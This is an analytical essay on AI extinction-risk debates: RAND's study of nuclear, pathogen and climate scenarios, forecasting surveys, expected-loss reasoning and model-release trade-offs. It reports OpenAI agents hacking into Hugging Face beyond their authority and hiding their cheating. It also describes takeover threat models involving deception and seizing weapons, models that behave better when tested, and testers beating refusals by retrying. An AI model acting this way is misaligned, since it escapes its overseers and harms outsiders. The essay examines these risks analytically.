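The team examined three threats. The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Why some people would survive | What might kill them too | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs | Nothing the team found | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
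| Engineered pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could revive the species | Several pathogens together, then attacks on isolated communities | Possible, but the team could not say whether it was likely |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | After ordinary climate change, people could move, if necessary to the poles | A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, which last for centuries | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

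In all three cases an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead. A pandemic that killed the people who run power stations and data centres would probably shut down the AI before it could reach the remote villages. Vermeer concludes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident, but that somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

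Combining methods would make extinction easier to cause. A pathogen would not have to kill as large a share of people if nuclear weapons then hit the remaining population centres. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters, so extinction might come long after the initial catastrophe.

The study gives good reason to doubt casual claims that a nuclear war started by AI would kill everyone. It does not estimate a probability, and it covers only dangers that its three researchers could work out themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods in the study. One reader replied that the critics should give at least one example of another method. That is a reasonable request, but failing to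 think of one would not prove much about what a far more intelligent system could do.

The Observatory's other objection is that an AI could force or persuade humanity to submit after killing relatively few people. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country. In 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once humanity had submitted, the AI could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors.

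This weakens RAND's conclusion because people who had lost control might keep the power stations running, so the AI would not need to survive without maintainers at the start. In the Dutch example, though, the German army already had soldiers, weapons and a state behind it, while an AI would have to obtain the equivalent. The occupation also ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany, and there would be no outside army if all of humanity had surrendered. The objection therefore supports treating a *permanent* loss of control as a separate category, whether or not extinction follows.

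### Whether extinction is the right test

RAND found that a nuclear war would not cause extinction, but it could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. The 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay uses this result to argue that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. The essay argues that the debate has focused too much on far-fetched extinctions and too little on plausible catastrophes, especially those people might cause with AI.

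A government should protect its nuclear command systems even if some people would survive a nuclear war. RAND's study describes three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive officials with false messages or manipulated sensor data, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic and recommends reducing the number of warheads.

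The essay also argues that the study is inconsistent, because an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet should also be able to make more warheads. One answer is that warheads need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce, while factories can already make the gases. But the weight of gas needed is nearly that of the plastic the world produces in a year. An AI would have trouble hiding that much production, so the objection does identify a weakness in the scenario.

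The objection is weaker against the separate category itself. A hospital that reviews deaths separately from injuries still tries to prevent both. The separation is useful where extinction and survivable catastrophes need different precautions. Stored food and isolated shelters, for example, could help people rebuild after a nuclear war but would be little use against an AI that was looking for survivors. In many other cases the same precautions help with both. Vermeer's proposals to improve pandemic surveillance and restrict the most potent greenhouse gases would reduce survivable catastrophes as well as the chance of extinction.

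The two essayists also write that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and that every prominent incident happened in a test designed to push a model to its limits. They compare these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes to learn when it will fail. The two kinds of test do share that purpose, but the agents at OpenAI damaged a company outside the test, and a model, unlike an aircraft, might recognise a test and behave better until it is deployed.

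Their account of the Hugging Face break-in may even help the other side. They argue that the agents did not act of their own will. Earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, which taught the models both to cheat and to cover it up. The agents then received impossible tasks, a nearly unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured environment. This explanation involves no consciousness or malice, but it describes how an ordinary training mistake could teach a model to hide its actions, one of the abilities loss of control would require.

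The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that alignment assumes a single human will. Even a rule against killing people is controversial in practice, because armed forces are building autonomous weapons. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to follow humanity's values in general, but preventing extinction requires much less agreement. Two governments at war could still both want some people to survive.

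### Ranking extinction above present harms

Treating extinction as a separate category does not settle how much attention other harms should get. Hinton has sometimes also ranked extinction above them. In 2023, CNN asked him why he had not spoken up when Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 after warning about harms such as bias. He answered that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as an AI takeover.

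The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini criticised this answer in The Boston Globe, although both were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction. They wrote that talk of larger risks should not divert attention from existing harms, and that playing down those harms benefits only the companies.

Hinton may be right about which risk is more severe, but his comparison is a poor answer to CNN's question, because supporting a colleague in 2020 would not have prevented him from warning about superintelligence in 2023. Ranking risks matters more when people have to choose between them, for instance when two research groups apply for the same grant. Experiments have found little sign that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about other harms, but there is less evidence about its effects on funding and legislation.

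Bengio broadly shares Hinton's fears but did not rank them this way. According to Fortune (2023), he thought the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious, and that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help.

### Shared causes and shared remedies

Some supporters of the 2023 statement reject the choice between present harms and extinction because they think both have the same causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), volunteers who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, point to two such causes in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

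Developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. A health system in the United States used a program to direct care to the patients who needed it most. As its designers had specified, the program estimated need from past spending. Because of racism, less money had gone to Black patients, so the program underestimated how much care they needed.

The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed to release its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI systems for efficiency, and its false accusations of fraud pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to encourage companies to hand more and more decisions to systems that nobody fully controls.

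The four proposed remedies are public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's effects on society. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also test whether a model can copy itself or escape control.

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) similarly argue that regulators should oversee AI at every major stage: design, training, deployment and any later adjustments to the model. Testers who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, for example, can find toxic answers and learn how easily someone could manipulate the model or extract dangerous information. Liability for accidents with self-driving cars could make developers more careful in general. They also argue that once a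 law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with more advanced systems, and that fear of catastrophe may win votes for rules that also protect privacy.

Risks with the same cause do not always have the same remedy. The health program's operators could change its measure of need once researchers had found the mistake. According to people who fear extinction, a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal would prevent such a correction. Monitoring large amounts of computing power might reveal that a company was training a very advanced model, but it would probably miss a small facial recognition program used by a police department. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, while Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that addressing one kind of risk will impede work on the other. That may be true of writing a law, but the agency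 that enforces it still has to divide its inspectors between police departments and AI companies.

### What two opposing groups agreed on

Another approach is to look for measures that people can support without agreeing about the future. In July 2025, some of the researchers behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of eleven points of agreement by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor from *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

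Much of the agreement depends on the term *strong AGI*. Here it means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both groups accepted | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but would not be if strong AGI arrived within ten years | The *AI 2027* group thought this more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI requires slow feedback from the real world |
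| Tests of ability | AI may soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029 | How far benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work against superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | The *AI 2027* group might allow this later, after rigorous proof that a system was safe |
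| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an explosion in ability or run short of real-world data |

Both groups also want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire more technical experts. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.

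Their forecasts differed less than their reputations suggest. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. At the time, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving by 2030, Larsen by 2033 and Lifland by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

The list is useful because it gives governments several measures to adopt without first deciding who is right. But the two sides agreed more easily because most of the points concern the few years before strong AGI. They did not resolve whether controls other than alignment would still work after that, and this question matters most to the case for treating extinction as a special danger.

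The break-in at Hugging Face the following summer also revealed a gap in the shared rule against handing critical systems over to AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers even though nobody had given them authority over those machines. Good security is therefore as necessary as limiting what people delegate to AI.

### A broad or a narrow safety movement

People who want to prevent extinction also disagree about whether to campaign on other harms. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published the next month, argued that the movement needed a much wider base. It cited a 2025 poll in which every demographic group put existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

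Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw far larger crowds. He blames all these problems on the power of investors and executives who answer to nobody, so he sees a campaigner against extinction and a parent worried about chatbots as having a common opponent. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is still most concerned about extinction but thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to reach that issue.

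Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that a movement trying to address everyone's complaints will drop the issue of extinction. He argues that popular demands do not always make good policy, and that a badly run campaign could waste the credibility of the movement's experts and the public's vague support for regulation, which are its two main assets. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the laws contain. He expects Congress to ignore safety advocates' concerns if they stay out of politics.

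Events in early 2026 gave some support to both men. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, which showed that popular anger had reached Congress. But Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that AI populism was not working out quite as traditional safety advocates had hoped. A halt to construction might slow the training of advanced models, but it would not by itself require anyone to test them for dangerous abilities.

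Views within the movement vary more than the dispute suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found that many considered a takeover by misaligned AI the main threat, but he met more opposition to the traditional views than he had expected. When asked about the movement's mistakes, the experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity, according to Transformer.

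Alarming language also carries risks. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI. Transformer suggested that political organising might give frightened people a better outlet. One attack is weak evidence for that, and people in a larger movement can be reckless too. The Center for AI Safety had parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that burning down the AI companies' labs was a proper reaction to their race. He later said he regretted the wording.

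Coxon's resignation in September complicated the case for broadening the discussion beyond extinction. A warning about extinction that didn't bring in jobs or data centres reached an enormous audience within days. However, that attention may not translate into votes, since very few people rank AI above other issues.

Narayanan and Kapoor share the movement's complaint that governments neglect preparation for catastrophes. In AI as Normal Technology, they credit effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, with championing pandemic preparation. But they reject treating AI's contribution to biological risk as a problem for AI alignment to solve. On their view, a broader movement would need to change the solutions it proposes as well as its slogans. It would need to campaign for disease surveillance, even though voters tend to reward relief after a disaster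 more than preparation for one.

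## Whether speculative risks can be ranked below others

A government with a limited budget could rank the least certain dangers last, but dangers are uncertain for different reasons. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor classify risks by the kind of uncertainty behind them. They call a risk *speculative* if further research may show that it is zero.

### An asteroid and a nuclear war

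In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, so the true chance was 0% or 100% unless somebody diverted it. The 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic*.

If an analyst puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation probably won't show whether one will happen, because that depends on future events. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *stochastic* uncertainty. Their definition of speculative risk includes the asteroid but not nuclear war.

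"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the AI risks it discusses. The story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips assumes that the system would take its goal literally, would seek power to achieve it, and would get access to important decisions despite this behavior. Research could show that some of these assumptions are false for the systems companies are building.

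A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid 2024 YR4 did. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using misalignment as a reason to restrict AI development, but they do not tell governments to ignore it. They support research and defences that would also help against other dangers. The AI Futures Project nevertheless reads their essay as advising policymakers not to focus on speculative risks, and gives two replies.

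### A difference of degree

The project's first reply is that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of either a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0% or 100%. Unknown facts could also be decisive in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents.

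The project is right that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of uncertainty. But forecasters know more about nuclear war than about misalignment. Nuclear weapons exist, and the United States used two in 1945, so nobody thinks the risk might be zero. One nuclear war in 80 years would imply a chance of about 27% over the next 25 years, which is within the range on Metaculus. The project rightly objects that no sensible forecaster would stop at this figure, since it would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on live television. The figure is still a better starting point than anyone has for misalignment, and the project accepts that the AI case is harder.

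Social harms are a more serious problem for the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor rank them above catastrophic risks, yet one of their examples, the harm that recommendation algorithms may do to social media users, is still disputed. Further research could find no harm, which would make this a speculative risk as well.

The same is true of many predictions about AI and politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's 2026 survey, in which the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Research might show that AI adds nothing to that danger.

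Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that social harms have precedents. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, so it is reasonable to expect something similar from AI. This is a good reason to take social harms seriously, but ranking risks by whether they have precedents is different from ranking them by whether research could show them to be zero.

### The example of COVID-19

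The AI Futures Project also argues that the distinction would be dangerous even if it were sound. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" saw how quickly the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that most of the world usually changes slowly, and that expecting a pandemic required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well outside China. Cowen was unsure who was right but leaned towards the growthers.

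The growthers were right, and waiting for certainty can be harmful when a danger grows quickly. If infections doubled every three days, waiting a month would let them grow about a thousandfold.

One weakness of the comparison is that pandemics had happened before, so COVID-19 was not speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The project answers that many people treated it as speculative at the time. That may be true, but it only shows that people can wrongly dismiss an established risk. Another weakness is that in early 2020 anyone could check the growthers' prediction against new case counts every day, while there is no similar trend in deaths from AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a projection from those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology and not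 the systems people fear.

COVID-19 is also only one example, chosen with hindsight. The project itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. A fairer test would collect many warnings that relied on plausible but unproven assumptions, count how many came true, and add up what was lost by acting on the rest.

The project's argument is strongest against people who treat an unproven danger as if it were proven safe. It does not establish how much to spend on reducing such a danger.

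### How far the estimates diverge

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about AI catastrophe several times. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a follow-up with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. For the 2026 survey, the institute questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

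AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, asking them for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, with a quarter above 1% |
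| April–May 2023 | Worried group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| April–May 2023 | Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

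The worried group's estimate in 2023 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. The rows cover different outcomes, from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of everyone, so they do not form a trend. In the 2023 follow-up, very low well-being could also count as an existential catastrophe.

The researchers' median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, which can exaggerate a change in the median. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, so the median only just reached that figure. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, but respondents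 answered before that summer's incidents.

Wording can make a large difference in such surveys. In 2023, researchers' median date for an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 69 years earlier than their median date for an even chance of automating every *occupation*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as a framing effect. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned people to three versions of the question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and that the median answer to each was 5% or 10% in 2023. This is good evidence that small changes in wording did not matter much, but it can't show whether asking about extinction at all makes it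 seem more likely.

The answers also depend on who is asked. When organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event have probably already thought about the danger.

Individual warnings are even harder to compare. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers ten years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

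Even when estimates of a risk agree, their agreement may be weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers converged on 10%, but the models are trained on published text and may be repeating the surveys, so their answers are not 241 independent pieces of evidence.

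### Why the numbers are hard to check

Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk not unreasonable but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difficulty in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, known as a *reference class*, as insurers do with car accidents, or on a model of how the event comes about. Astronomers use both for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use a model of how impacts become rarer as asteroids get larger to estimate the frequency of larger impacts that nobody has seen.

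Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class and no tested model from which to estimate its probability. Researchers have compared it with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Estimates therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and policymakers might look for those with the best record.

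Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of ordinary forecasts cannot show who is good at estimating rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times too high. Yet under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts before anyone could be reasonably sure which was better. This assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 might be enough, which is still far too many to be practical.

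*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as one tool among several. Forecasts let people see who has been accurate about AI progress and can complement written scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor also value forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasting extinction.

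A reader of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot say that restricting AI would probably increase it. They argue that anyone who wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it first. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it does not make their prediction more reliable.

### An expected-loss example

An *expected loss* is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In 2025, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Not all of these losses involved AI, but they can serve as an example of a well-measured harm. At the same rate, losses over ten years would total nearly $210 billion.

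Suppose an AI catastrophe has a chance of between 0.01% and 10% over those ten years. The table covers both an economic disaster costing $10 trillion and a disaster that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, with each life arbitrarily valued at $1 million.

| Chance within ten years | Expected loss from the economic disaster | Expected loss from the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $80 billion |
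| 0.1% | $10 billion | $800 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $8 trillion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Chance at which it overtakes cybercrime | 2.1% | 0.026% |

The economic disaster ranks below cybercrime at a 1% chance and above it at 10%, so the order depends on which forecast one accepts. The deadlier disaster ranks first across almost the whole range of forecasts. People who worry that AI could kill a tenth of humanity or more can therefore give this a very low probability and still rank it first. If they consider extinction infinitely bad, any chance above zero is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational.

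Averaging the estimates does not remove the problem. If the four probabilities in the table are equally plausible, their mean is 2.8%, which puts the economic disaster above cybercrime. But the 10% estimate contributes nine tenths of that mean. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.3%, which puts cybercrime first. Bates made a similar point in his contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warned that the mean is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

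The most serious risk may also not be the best one to spend money on. Suppose one programme could prevent 5% of cybercrime, saving $10.5 billion over the decade, while another of equal cost could reduce the chance of the economic disaster from 10% to 9.9%. Even on the most pessimistic estimate of the risk, the second would save an expected $10 billion, slightly less than the first. Policymakers need to know how much a programme would change the probability of a disaster, which surveys about extinction do not cover.

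### Choosing without a single probability

Economists and planners have rules for making decisions when people cannot agree on the odds. The figures below are invented, and higher figures mean greater losses.

| Policy | Loss if the risk is close to zero | Loss if the risk is large |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10 | 100 |
| Measures that help either way | 5 | 60 |
| Strict limits on AI development | 50 | 20 |

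A strongly precautionary government would choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means strict limits, whose worst-case loss is 50. People can support that choice without agreeing on a probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

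Another rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible *regret* is smallest. Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the one that would have been best in hindsight. Strict limits could turn out 45 points worse than the best choice, while measures that help either way could be at most 40 points worse, so this rule narrowly favours the more moderate policy.

Both rules avoid relying on a single probability, but they still depend on whether strict limits would work, which is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits could make catastrophe worse, partly because more users would rely on the same few models and share their weaknesses. If strict limits led to a loss of 70 instead of 20 in the dangerous world, the moderate measures would rank first under either rule.

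Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *robust* policies, which still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and requirements to report harmful incidents. In the table, the moderate measures are better than carrying on as before in both worlds, so they can be adopted without settling the odds. But they still leave a loss of 60 if the risk is large. The reader who objected to the 2024 essay asked why policies should be required to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

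The two authors concede that, if the risk is high, open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend promoting such models cautiously for now while preparing to change course.

Governments can also pay for research that narrows the range. In the cybercrime example, a study that put the chance of the economic disaster below 2.1% would lower that risk's rank for anyone who had assumed 10%. When a risk is speculative, there is more reason to fund research on it, because research can do more to reduce this kind of uncertainty. A speculative risk could come first in a research budget and still be a poor reason to ban a product.

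Researchers can already study parts of the extinction argument. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested in the same report that a superintelligent AI could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that building a virus is like using Lego without instructions, because one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. Researchers can't test a superintelligence that does not exist, but they can measure how often people complete steps in building a virus with AI's help.

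However, evidence does not always lead people to agree. The report on the 2022 tournament found that few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. Research is also useful only if it produces an answer before companies build the systems it concerns. The astronomers had seven years before YR4 could hit Earth, but AI researchers do not know how long they have.

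### Misaligned behaviour in 2025 and 2026

Leading models had shown some deception by 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor treated that deception as an engineering problem. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was harder to treat as routine, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

Misalignment on this scale is documented, so it is no longer speculative. Catastrophic misalignment is still speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, because OpenAI's agents caused limited damage and did not gain lasting power over anyone. In Big Technology, Kantrowitz similarly calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" but thinks the break-in makes it unwise to dismiss the fears. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano goes further and sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term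 (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

The incidents should still change some estimates. Suppose somebody thought there was a 50% chance that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment was zero, and that incidents like these were twice as likely if the risk was real. After seeing them, that person should lower the 50% to 33%. The risk would still be speculative, so the label is too coarse to reflect this change. A list of the assumptions behind the risk, with the evidence for each, would be more informative. The break-in, for example, weakens the case for relying on early tests but provides little evidence about whether a future system could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

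Evidence could remove the label "speculative" from catastrophic misalignment more easily by showing that the risk is real than by showing that it is zero. If an AI system in an experiment repeatedly defeated serious attempts to correct it, there would be little doubt that the risk was real. Showing that the risk is zero would require ruling out every such system that anyone might build, and no measurement could do that in the way that measuring an asteroid's orbit can rule out an impact. Research might therefore leave catastrophic misalignment in the same position as nuclear war, which everyone agrees is possible, though nobody can say how likely it is.

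## Trade-offs in releasing a capable model

A company that has trained a powerful model can keep it for internal use, give it to a few organisations that defend against attacks, offer it to the public with safeguards, or publish its weights for anyone to download. The choice affects who benefits from the model and who is left exposed to harm.

| Option | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Can the company reverse it? |
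|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer, which can still use the model; people whom attackers would have harmed with it | Outsiders who go without its benefits; anyone harmed by an accident inside the company | Yes, by releasing it later, though the lost time is gone |
| Access for selected defenders | The chosen organisations and their customers | Organisations left out of the programme | Mostly, though it cannot take back what a partner has leaked |
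| Public access with safeguards | Users and the company | Victims of people who get around the safeguards; honest users whose requests the model refuses | Partly. It can tighten or withdraw access but cannot undo an attack |
| Open weights | Researchers, small companies and people who need privacy or low costs | Anyone a user harms | No |

Developers can combine these options. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-6 Astra than the public got. It also released the model in phases, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026).

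The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard, but permanently loses these powers once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone with the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped British and American government testers with attacks without any pushback, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

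Even public access through a website is hard to take back completely, because a competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. Developers call this distillation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying it strengthened its protections against distillation in GPT-6.2.

### The costs of restriction

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it tightened its default limits on help with cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company admits that this blocks some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Defenders without special access therefore got less help, even though the new models were more capable. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser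 flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Restricting a model can also delay defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right, since few hospitals have engineers like Hugging Face's.

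Open models are often cheaper too, which benefits both defenders and criminals. When the testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks, an attack cost $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

A restricted programme also gives power to the company that runs it, because that company decides who counts as a defender. A bank outside the programme may be running software with flaws that a rival inside it has already fixed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists wider distribution of decision-making power as a benefit of open models, along with innovation, competition and transparency. AISI adds that an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, and that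 the developer cannot change or withdraw the model. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* summarises a broader complaint from critics of restrictions, that constraining models holds back useful products while doing little to prevent harm. This is most convincing when attackers lack something other than the model, such as laboratory skill, and less so when the hard part of an attack is finding a flaw to exploit and the model can find it.

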